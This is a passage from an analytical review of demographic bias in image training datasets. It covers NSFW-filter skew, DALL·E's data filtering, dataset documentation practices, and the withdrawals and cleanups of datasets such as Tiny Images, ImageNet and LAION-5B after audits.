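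To find out what made LAION's classifier flag a picture, the researchers covered random parts of each picture and measured how the classifier's score changed. The score depended mostly on faces, especially women's. In one picture, it depended on a woman's face even though the man next to her was showing much more skin. Many of the few men who were flagged had features that people associate with women. CLIP-distance also misclassified pictures of sausages and doughnuts.

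All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. On Conceptual Captions, LAION's classifier flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. The audit had only 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people from that dataset and didn't separate them by gender, so part of this gap could come from a different mix of men and women in the two groups. Younger people also had higher rates. LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of people aged 15 to 29 and 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64.

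These error rates are high enough to change a dataset's gender balance. The test pictures from Conceptual Captions included 1.75 pictures of men for every picture of women. Removing everything that LAION's classifier flagged would raise that ratio to about 2.13, while using NSFW-CNN would barely change it. A dataset maker can therefore avoid most of the damage by choosing a different classifier, provided that classifier catches enough of the images that should be removed. The audit didn't test this because the researchers chose not to collect pornography.

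Prabhu and Birhane used NSFW-CNN in their earlier audit of ImageNet. On Conceptual Captions, this classifier wrongly flags women about six times as often as men. Some of the audit's link between women and nudity could therefore come from the classifier's errors, though this doesn't apply to the 61 images that volunteers confirmed.

Safety filters also miss some sexually explicit text. Hong and colleagues looked at about 400,000 image-text pairs that had already passed DataComp's safety filter. Among those from websites that a security company had categorised as unsafe for work, they found 211 sexually explicit captions. At that rate, the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs would contain nearly 7 million. The CLIP filter removed 200 of the 211 and left 11 in.

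### What OpenAI found when it filtered DALL·E 2's data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, describes how filtering sexual and violent pictures out of the training data affected an image generator. OpenAI set its safety filter to catch as many of these pictures as possible, even if it also removed many acceptable ones. The filter removed about 5% of the images, most of which didn't break any rules. In the remaining captions, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

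To test how filtering affects a model, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the original data and the other on the filtered data. When prompted with "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of pass rates, because the two models differed only in their training data.

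The overall change in the captions seems too small to explain this result. Suppose 70% of the CEOs in the original pictures were men. Removing 6% of the men and 14% of the women would raise their share only to about 72%:

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.94}{0.70 \times 0.94 + 0.30 \times 0.86} \approx 0.72$$

The filter may have removed a much larger share of the female CEOs than of women in general, or the model may have amplified a small change. OpenAI didn't publish the number of images behind the comparison, so readers can't tell which.

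OpenAI corrected the problem by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a simple classifier to estimate whether an image came from the original data or the filtered data, then gave each image the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{original} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the original data gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so it counts as much as four copies. Images that resemble what the filter removed get the highest weights. OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a very accurate one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of images the filter had made scarcer.

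OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and on the examples that had shown the problem, it behaved much more like the unfiltered one. As a broader check, OpenAI recounted the caption words with the weights applied, and the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original levels. The method doesn't require anyone to list the affected groups in advance. But it only restores the original balance, which had already produced mostly male CEOs, and it relies on the remaining pictures of women without bringing back those the filter removed.

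For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst content, such as graphic sexual images, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI says this gave the model more training data and made it less biased against generating women, but gives no figures.

In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in the generated images were mostly white, young and female. The new filters may not have caused this, since users may have asked for such pictures. The early model also sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, in response to innocent prompts. OpenAI dealt with these problems after training by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to prompts and by checking the finished images.

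### Does curated data make models fairer?

Sarridis and colleagues' 2026 study of 194 CLIP-type models seems to support filtering. Besides the CelebA hair-colour test, it used a harder test called UrbanCars, in which models classify cars as urban, such as sedans, or country, such as pickups. Each picture combines a car with a background and another object, either of which can be misleading. For example, a pickup might appear on a city street next to a traffic light. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the hardest of the eight combinations of car type, background and object.

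Larger models did better on ImageNet-1K, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy, but on UrbanCars the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.05. When only model size changed, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 percentage points. The amount of training data mattered more, with a correlation of 0.41.

The study also found a 25-point gap in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars between models trained on DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B, two datasets of similar size. It describes DFNDR-2B as curated and CommonCrawl-2.5B as unfiltered, and attributes the gap to curation alone. The table shows averages for these and three other datasets.

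| Training data | Description in the study | ImageNet-1K accuracy | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Curated and "reinforced" | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Curated | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | Unfiltered | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

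The gap appears only in the test about cars. On CelebA's faces, the averages for DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B are almost identical.

CommonCrawl-2.5B was also almost certainly curated. Hugging Face identifies *metaclip-h14-fullcc2.5b*, a public model trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs, as a MetaCLIP model. MetaCLIP is a method for curating data, described in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023). Like OpenAI when it built CLIP's training set, Xu, Xie and colleagues kept only captions that matched one of about 500,000 words and phrases, and limited how many pairs each word or phrase could contribute. The limit was 170,000 for the dataset of 2.5 billion pairs. Their three largest models are the same sizes as three in the CommonCrawl-2.5B group, and each one's accuracy on ImageNet-1K is within 1.3 points of its counterpart's.

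So the 25-point gap probably reflects two ways of curating data. Xu and colleagues avoided filtering with a model, partly to keep its biases out of the data, while DFNDR-2B's makers used a model trained to select good pairs.

The two datasets also differ in other ways. DFNDR-2B is "reinforced", meaning its makers added captions and other training signals generated by existing models. DFN-2B, which used a similar filter without reinforcement, scored 62.8% on UrbanCars, much closer to the CommonCrawl-2.5B average. The models differ too. The CommonCrawl-2.5B average comes from five models, of which the two smallest scored about 70% and the three largest scored 27% to 56%. A different mix of model sizes could have made the gap much smaller.

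DataComp-1B and CommonPool-12.8B make a better comparison, because the first is a filtered subset of the second. Their averages differ by about one point on each bias test, in opposite directions. But the "unfiltered" label may be wrong here too. Gadre and colleagues' results imply that a model trained on the whole pool would score 72.3% on ImageNet-1K, while the CommonPool-12.8B models average 74.7%. Some of them were therefore probably trained on filtered versions of the pool.

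Even if curation improves worst-group accuracy, that wouldn't contradict Hong and colleagues' findings, because a filter can improve the captions and still remove more pictures of women than of men. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, with accurate captions on only 200 in each group. A filter removes every picture with a bad caption, but keeps 180 of the accurately captioned pictures of women and 195 of those of men. Women's share of the dataset falls from 50% to 48%, while the share of accurate captions rises from 20% to 100%. A model trained on the filtered data may well recognise both women and men better, but favour men slightly more when a prompt doesn't mention gender.

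Worst-group accuracy would show the change in accuracy but not the change in the model's associations. Measuring both would require training the same model on the same pool with and without the CLIP filter, then testing each version's accuracy for each group and its associations. Developers can have both accurate captions and balance by filtering first and then balancing what is left, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did for SigLIP.

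## Whether dataset documentation gets written and makes a difference

Unlike filtering and balancing, which change a dataset's contents, documentation aims to change how people use the dataset. A developer who knows that a collection of faces is mostly white and male can look for another one, or at least test the finished model on other people.

Documentation can reduce bias by changing what users do, but only if someone records the limitation, a user reads about it, and that user then chooses another dataset or tests the model differently. Suppose makers record the problem in 40% of skewed datasets, half of the users read the record, and a quarter of those readers act on it. Documentation then affects only 5% of uses (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25). It could also reduce bias without any readers, if writing it leads the makers to notice a problem and fix it before release.

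### Datasheets, dataset cards and Croissant

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet has about 50 questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They recommend that dataset makers read all the questions before collecting data, then answer each group at the relevant stage.

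Several questions bear directly on race and gender:

- Does the dataset identify groups of people, for example by age or gender, and what share does each group have?
- Does it contain anything offensive?
- Did the people in it consent?
- Could its composition or labelling lead to stereotyping or unfair treatment, and what could users do about that?
- Are there tasks for which nobody should use it?

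ImageNet's makers would have had to read the names of all its categories of people to answer the second question properly, and they did that only years after releasing the dataset.

An early draft of the datasheet put legal and ethical questions in a separate section. When Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip that section, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. They also reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no.

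A dataset card is a shorter document that appears on a dataset's page on Hugging Face, one of the largest websites for sharing models and datasets. The site's template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information. The considerations section covers biases, social impact and other limitations, much the same topics that the product teams had skipped.

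Croissant is a documentation format that software can read, unlike datasheets and cards, which are written for people. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) describes a file that records a dataset's name, licence and creators, where its files are, how they fit together, and which parts are labels or test data. A program can use this file to load the dataset without custom code. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents an extension that adds fields for biases, limitations, social impact and the demographics of the people who labelled the data. Most of these fields hold free text, so a program can check whether someone has filled in the bias field but not whether the answer is good.

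By 2024, three large repositories had Croissant files for more than 400,000 datasets. We can infer little about bias from that number, because repositories can produce the basic file from information they already hold. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that writes the files automatically, but it includes the responsible-AI fields only if the user supplies them.

### How often makers record limitations

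In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) checked all 6,758 datasets that were on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022 and found that 71.52% had no card or an empty one. They then read a random sample of 321 of the remaining 1,925 cards. The description section had content in 68% of them, and the considerations section in 9%. Only 12% described who had annotated the data. The sample suggests that only about one in 40 of all the datasets had anything written in the considerations section.

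Eight months later, the site had more than three times as many datasets, but the share with a non-empty card had barely risen. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) counted 24,065 datasets on 16 March 2023 and found that 30.9% had one. Those datasets received 95.0% of all downloads.

The most popular datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0% had something in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, however, the considerations section made up only 2.1% of the text, or 21 words in a card of 1,000. (The paper's discussion says that about 2% of cards contain the section, which seems to confuse the share of text with the share of cards.)

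The link between a dataset's popularity and the completeness of its card may hold mainly at the extremes. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues split their sample into a more downloaded and a less downloaded half and found no significant difference in how complete the cards were. The link also does not show that good cards attract users, since a popular dataset may have more people willing to write about it.

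A third survey, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), took 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories and looked for specific information on the page where users download the data. The paper went online in 2025, but a conference had published it in 2023, so its data are from 2023 or earlier. The table gives the share of datasets with each kind of information.

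| Information on the download page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the dataset for | 92% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| How the makers collected the data | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 32% | 24% | 56% | 44% |
| Licence and terms of use | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive content or biases | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
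| Uses to avoid | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only three of the 100 datasets had any information about offensive content or biases. The researchers deliberately excluded the papers that introduced the datasets from their analysis. Those papers may contain some of the missing information, but someone who downloads a dataset may never read them.

Rondina and colleagues found that information was nearly always present where a repository's page layout had a place for it, as with licences, and often absent elsewhere. Repositories could probably get more dataset makers to write about bias by adding a required field for it, but they couldn't ensure that the answers were useful.

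These surveys provide little evidence about image datasets in particular. Yang, Liang and Zou note that Hugging Face leaned towards language data, and Rondina and colleagues collected their data before the site had expanded into computer vision.

Akhtar and colleagues tested Croissant by asking nine volunteers to fill in 16 fields for ten well-known datasets, including the image datasets COCO, CIFAR-10 and Visual Genome. Three people worked on each dataset, and they could consult the dataset itself, its Hugging Face card and the paper about it. In seven of the 30 cases, the volunteers reported that some fields were redundant or impossible to fill in, because details such as the annotators' demographics were missing or hard to find. For COCO, the three volunteers' answers about annotators and about sensitive information scored 0 for shared wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. The volunteers came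 from the group developing Croissant, so ordinary users would probably have struggled more. The 16 fields did not include the one for biases, so the test doesn't show whether people can fill it in.

The most recent large-scale figures are for models rather than datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 automatically generated records of Hugging Face models, each meant to list what went into the model. Only 39.35% of the records identified the training data, and 16.74% mentioned technical limitations. Some of the missing details may exist in a form that the software generating the records couldn't extract.

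Model cards look better in smaller samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found some information on bias and fairness in roughly 60% of 100 model cards, though it was often superficial. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. As with datasets, the cards people are most likely to see are probably better than average, but the presence of a section is weak evidence of its quality.

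### Whether readers notice and act

The best evidence on what readers do with dataset documentation comes from an experiment with 23 machine learning engineers, which Boyd reported in a 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, and a 2021 paper. In the assignment given to every engineer, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat offenders and eventually spot "suspicious behavior". The engineers had about 25 minutes to look at sample training data and plan what to do, while thinking aloud.

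Boyd had chosen the 171 sample photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. Eleven randomly selected engineers also received a datasheet stating that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white. Boyd then interviewed everyone, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal problems.

| Result | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
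|---|---|---|
| Raised any ethical issue while working | 7 | 4 |
| Raised one only in the interview | 3 | 8 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |
| Raised biased training data while working | 5 | 4 |
| Considered replacing the dataset | 4 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 engineers read at least part of the datasheet, and four of them raised their first ethical issue while reading it. So engineers will read such a document when it comes with the data. It is less certain that the datasheet made them more alert to ethical issues, because if it had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap of at least seven to four in its favour about 15% of the time.

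The gap almost disappears for bias in the training data. Five engineers who had a datasheet raised it, compared with four who didn't, even though the datasheet mentioned the skew. (These figures come from Boyd's breakdown by issue, whose totals don't quite match the text.) Some of the datasheet's apparent effect came from privacy concerns, which two engineers developed when they read that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication.

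The last row is the only sign that a datasheet might change which data people use. All four engineers would be in the datasheet group about 4% of the time by chance alone, but Boyd recorded many kinds of response, and one of them could easily show such a pattern by chance. At least one of the four also had a technical reason, since ordinary photographs don't look much like footage from a shop's cameras. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

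An engineer can also notice a skew without knowing how to correct it. The most common proposal was to change the demographic balance of the data, but the engineers disagreed about whether it should match the shops' customers, match the US population or represent each group equally. Two considered darkening the skin of white people in the photographs, though one quickly dropped the idea.

The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing. That may have made engineers in both groups more alert than usual. Eight engineers without a datasheet raised an issue once Boyd asked them about their plans, the data or ethics, so a manager who regularly asks such questions might get much of the benefit of a datasheet with less work.

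Nobody seems to have run a later trial of this kind or measured whether documentation makes models less biased. Boyd's engineers made plans but didn't train any models. A proper test would have some teams build models from documented datasets and others from the same datasets without documentation, then compare the models' association bias and worst-group accuracy.

The evidence that writing a datasheet makes people think is also weak. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. The participants found documentation useful, for example for helping new colleagues, but didn't connect the questions with the harm a dataset might do. They were mostly concerned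 with whether they had approval to use a dataset, and thought less about whether they should use it and what might go wrong.

Heger and colleagues say that their study did not evaluate datasheets. Participants received all the questions in one Word document, without guidance on when to answer them, and their datasets already existed. Someone who reads the questions before collecting any data might respond differently. Still, many dataset makers will probably get the questions as a form to fill in near the end of a project.

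### Accountability or formality

Documentation can be useful even if it doesn't change what developers do, because other people can check it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) argues that documentation helps reviewers and readers judge whether researchers had good reason to choose a dataset and followed its makers' guidelines. Auditors could question LAION's NSFW tags because LAION had published them, but OpenAI published neither CLIP's training data nor a count of who appears in it.

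Clear records also prevent mistakes in research. The 2026 study of 194 CLIP-type models wrongly described a curated training set as unfiltered. A short, accurate description attached to each model might have prevented that error.

For image datasets, useful details include who assigned the labels. According to Heger and colleagues, *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) argues that makers should disclose the unequal power between those who commission a dataset and those who label it, and question the assumptions behind labels such as race and gender. Doing so is also useful in practice because a figure for gender balance means little without the method behind it, as the conflicting counts of faces in LAION-5B showed.

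Documentation might become a formality because companies have reason to keep their answers vague, especially where a conference or a law requires them to write something. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet takes time to write and can expose an organisation to legal risk. They also warn that the questions are not a checklist and that the answers don't prove what a dataset contains. Makers of scraped datasets often have no demographic labels, so they can't say how many people of each group appear. They can honestly answer "unknown", but that doesn't help a user choose a dataset.

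People disagree most about automation. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, because writing one by hand is supposed to make the makers reflect and perhaps change the dataset. Heger's participants wanted as much automation as possible, and researchers are now building it, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). The two sides want documentation for different purposes. Software can reasonably fill in file counts, formats and even estimates of perceived gender if the purpose is to inform users, as long as the method is named. But a generated paragraph about bias defeats the purpose of reflection, because the makers may never have considered the question.

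Even careful documentation can go out of date. Gebru and colleagues chose Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face dataset from 2007, as one of their two worked examples, largely because its makers had documented it well. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, analyses nearly 1,000 papers that cite this dataset or two others, and describes all three as influential but ethically problematic. It traces ethical concerns to datasets and models that others derived from them, and to changes in technology and society. The makers could not have described most of this at the time of release.

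Gebru and colleagues included questions about maintenance in their datasheet template, such as whether a dataset's makers will correct labelling errors and publish a list of corrections. Rondina and colleagues checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets and found no such list on any of them.

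## What dataset makers, researchers and lawmakers did after the audits

After audits, some dataset makers have withdrawn a dataset or released a cleaned version, though lists of corrections may be rare. Companies have updated products, and conferences and lawmakers have introduced new rules. Some of these changes would have happened anyway. An audit is more likely to have caused a change if the change came soon afterwards and the people who made it cited the audit's findings.

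### Tiny Images and the datasets made from it

The clearest case is 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2006 dataset. Prabhu and Birhane published their audit of it in June 2020, and MIT removed the dataset after the news site The Register alerted the university to the problem (The Next Web, 2020). Its three creators apologised in a letter and asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete any copies, according to VentureBeat.

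The dataset's creators didn't try to clean it because, they explained, it had so many tiny pictures that even checking by hand might miss offensive ones. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, they said the dataset "will not be put back online". They named the offensive categories as their reason and acted within days of the press inquiry, so the audit almost certainly caused the withdrawal, though the journalists may have mattered as much as the paper.

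CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 pictures from Tiny Images, are still available and remain standard test sets. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that nobody systematically re-examined such related datasets after Tiny Images was withdrawn.

CIFAR-10 does little to spread the labels Prabhu and Birhane found, because its makers relabelled the pictures and its ten categories are all animals or vehicles. CIFAR-100, however, has five categories of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), so a model trained on it learns to sort people by perceived gender, using pictures of people who never agreed to appear. Tencent ML-Images is a bigger concern because it shares many of ImageNet's unsafe categories, and Luccioni and colleagues found it still active in 2022.

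### The cleaned ImageNet that few people use

ImageNet's clean-up is harder to credit to an audit, because Yang and colleagues were already working on it when Crawford and Paglen published their essay. Public criticism may still have sped up the release of the cleaned version in 2021.

Cleaning a dataset can make models less biased only if people train on the cleaned version. To find out whether they do, Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 pretrained models in timm, a popular library of vision models. The table shows which version of ImageNet-21K each model was trained on.

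| Version of ImageNet-21K | All 65 models | The 20 trained since the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned version, 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| Original version, 2011 | 24 | 9 |
| Google's own copy | 32 | 4 |
| Microsoft's own copy | 6 | 6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P, which leaves out small categories | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the models used a company's own copy of ImageNet, which the dataset's makers couldn't change. Google's copy has two extra categories, "picture" and "bleacher". Microsoft's copy lists the categories in a different order and still includes the ones the clean-up removed. ImageNet's website no longer offers the original version, but other sites do, including Academic Torrents.

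The 45 older models are little evidence of uptake, because their makers trained them before the cleaned version came out. The other 20 belong to only five model families, and all the models in each family used the same version, so they represent fewer than 20 separate decisions. One of the five families used the cleaned dataset, which is still a low rate but less striking than one model in 20.

Teams have a reason to keep using the old version of a dataset. To show that a new model design is better than an earlier one, they need to train both on the same data, so if they switched versions they would have to retrain the earlier model too.

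A model trained on the old version has learned to tell a "snob" from a "drug addict" by appearance. It won't necessarily label people with slurs, because developers usually fine-tune it on another dataset, often ImageNet-1K, whose categories replace the old ones. Luccioni and Crawford didn't measure how much of what the model learned from the old categories remains after fine-tuning.

Newer figures suggest that the original version is still more popular than the cleaned one. In March 2026, Hugging Face's *All the ImageNets*, a collection of copies for use with timm, showed about 4,930 downloads for the original and 692 for three copies of the cleaned version. The numbers vary over time, and Hugging Face's pages for individual copies showed 2,548 downloads in a month for the original (*imagenet 22k wds*) and 172 for the most downloaded cleaned copy (*imagenet w21 p*). In both sets of figures,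 the original had about 15 times as many downloads as that cleaned copy.

These counts probably exaggerate the difference, because people can also get the cleaned version from ImageNet's website. Someone who downloads a dataset also may not train a model on it.

The page for the original copy includes a note that a newer release left out nearly 3,000 categories of people, some of them offensive. Such explanations easily get lost when people copy a dataset. One Hugging Face user who re-uploaded the cleaned version noted that "for some reason" it had about 19,000 categories instead of 21,000.

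### Why withdrawn datasets stay in use

Withdrawing an entire dataset doesn't stop people from using it either. Peng and colleagues studied two datasets that their makers took down in April 2019, after an investigation into how the images were collected and used. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs, though it also included some private individuals. DukeMTMC was video recorded on Duke University's campus. The objections were mainly about consent and surveillance, but the same obstacles apply to stopping the use of a dataset withdrawn for racist labels.

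The researchers read about a fifth of the papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or their derivatives. In this sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times, which suggests totals of roughly 270 and 365. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a blog post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan about the same research, reports at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal. Some of the people who used these datasets must have started their projects before the takedowns, so the figures overstate how many chose a dataset after it had been taken down.

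Old copies persist partly because anyone who has the files can share them. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft removed it, according to Luccioni and colleagues. Researchers also build new datasets from old ones. Peng and colleagues couldn't find the original DukeMTMC, but they found two derived datasets that still contained its images, along with five derived from MS-Celeb-1M.

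Models trained on a dataset can also remain available after the dataset is withdrawn. The researchers found 21 GitHub repositories containing models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available when they checked. Eighteen had licences that allowed commercial use, although Microsoft had restricted the dataset to non-commercial research. A company could use one of these models without handling the withdrawn pictures.

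Many makers also don't explain why they withdrew a dataset. Microsoft left only filler text on the MS-Celeb-1M website and told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's page stopped loading, and one of its creators apologised in the student newspaper. A researcher who finds a copy elsewhere may not know that anything is wrong with it. Of the six withdrawn or partly withdrawn datasets that Luccioni and colleagues reviewed, only Tiny Images came with a public request to stop using it.

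*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), the one later count, found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. Use may have fallen, but the two studies searched differently. The later one searched Google for the dataset's name and "GitHub", which could easily miss a project that mentions the dataset only in passing.

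Luccioni and colleagues proposed that makers publish a report whenever they withdraw a dataset, explaining why and what users should do, and that a central directory track these reports. Two years later, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), there was still no standard process. The website Papers with Code was one of the few places to check. It marked Tiny Images and MS-Celeb-1M as withdrawn, but it closed in July 2025. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) suggests searching data repositories and news stories for how people have used a dataset.

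### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION took its datasets offline the same day (LAION, 2023).

Audits of sexist and racist content hadn't had this effect. After Birhane and colleagues published theirs in October 2021, LAION kept LAION-400M online and released the much larger LAION-5B the next year. The law probably explains the difference. LAION's takedown notice says data protection law requires the immediate deletion of child abuse images, but no such rule applies to stereotyped captions.

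LAION cleaned the dataset by comparing hashes, which meant it did not have to open the suspected links. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files have the same hash. LAION had stored hashes of its images in early 2023. Two child protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION removed the 2,236 matches it found.

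LAION (2024) calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only for images the organisations already knew about, since this method can't find an abuse image that nobody has reported.

The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion pairs, in two versions. One also leaves out pairs that have both a very high NSFW score and suspicious words in the caption. The stricter version removes most sexual images by dropping the roughly 176 million pairs with an NSFW score above 0.45. Neither version targets slurs or racial stereotypes.

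The stricter filter could make the gender balance worse, because its scores come from LAION's own classifier, which wrongly flagged far more women than men when Leu and colleagues tested it. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues counted faces only in the re-released dataset, so their results can't show whether the filter changed the balance.

LAION made it easier to switch to the cleaned version than ImageNet's makers did. On Hugging Face, the old link to the English part now leads to the cleaned data. LAION's collection page showed about 12,100 downloads of that cleaned part in April 2026. But the redirect also causes LAION's dataset page to list models from 2023 as trained on a dataset that didn't exist until 2024.

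Laboratories that had already downloaded the images have to clean their own copies. They can compare the old table of links with the new one and delete the images whose links were removed. LAION has urged laboratories to do this but can't force them to. The comparison doesn't reveal which links led to suspected abuse, because tens of millions of harmless links were removed along with them.

Thiel's report also recommended that developers stop, where feasible, distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. People who already had the model could keep using it, and *Newer Is Not Fairer* included it in its tests in 2026.

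### The retest of face-analysis companies

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides the best evidence that an audit can change products. It repeated the test from *Gender Shades*, which had named IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. The retest, in August 2018, covered new versions of the three companies' products and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't tested.

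The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Overall error rates at those companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

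The study can't show whether the named companies improved more than the others, because it has no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos. Either company might have improved a lot from a worse starting point. The study shows only that the named companies had smaller gaps in 2018, and IBM's gap wasn't much smaller than Kairos's. The companies also differed in other ways. Kairos, for example, was a small private firm.

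The timing is stronger evidence that the audit prompted these improvements. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving its results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The companies might have improved their software anyway, but all three are unlikely to have sharply reduced the same errors within months of the audit for unrelated reasons.

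The size of the improvement is less certain, since the retest used the same portraits as the first audit. The companies hadn't received the portraits, but the published paper gave enough detail to recreate the set, so they could have tuned their systems to similar pictures. The error rate also depends on which answers are counted. IBM counted only answers in which its system was at least 99% confident and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the retest found 17.0%.

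In June 2020, during large protests against police racism across the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell the technology to US police for the time being. The audit may have helped persuade the companies that the technology was risky, but it was more than two years old by then, so the protests are a more likely reason for the timing.

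### Conference rules

Conferences can discourage the use of withdrawn datasets by rejecting papers that rely on them. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring a statement about a paper's broader impact in 2020. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist and opened a separate track for papers about datasets. Peng and colleagues recommended that conferences also require researchers to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. NeurIPS now tells researchers in its Code of Ethics not to use datasets that their makers have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

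Since 2025, NeurIPS has required new datasets in its datasets and benchmarks track to include a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a machine-readable format. The 2022 ethics guidelines for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, encouraged authors to discuss possible harms but did not require it.

These conference rules followed the best-known audits, but it's hard to show that any one audit led to them. Peng and colleagues suggest three reasons why ImageNet's labels came under scrutiny only a decade after its release: growing public concern, more opportunities to publish critical work, and changing ideas about researchers' responsibilities. The same trends could have led to the rules. Peng and colleagues' counts of withdrawn datasets still in use stop in 2020, too early to show whether the rules work.

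### Laws on training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to train "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of face recognition. Developers must use sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information such as race to find and correct these biases. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind.

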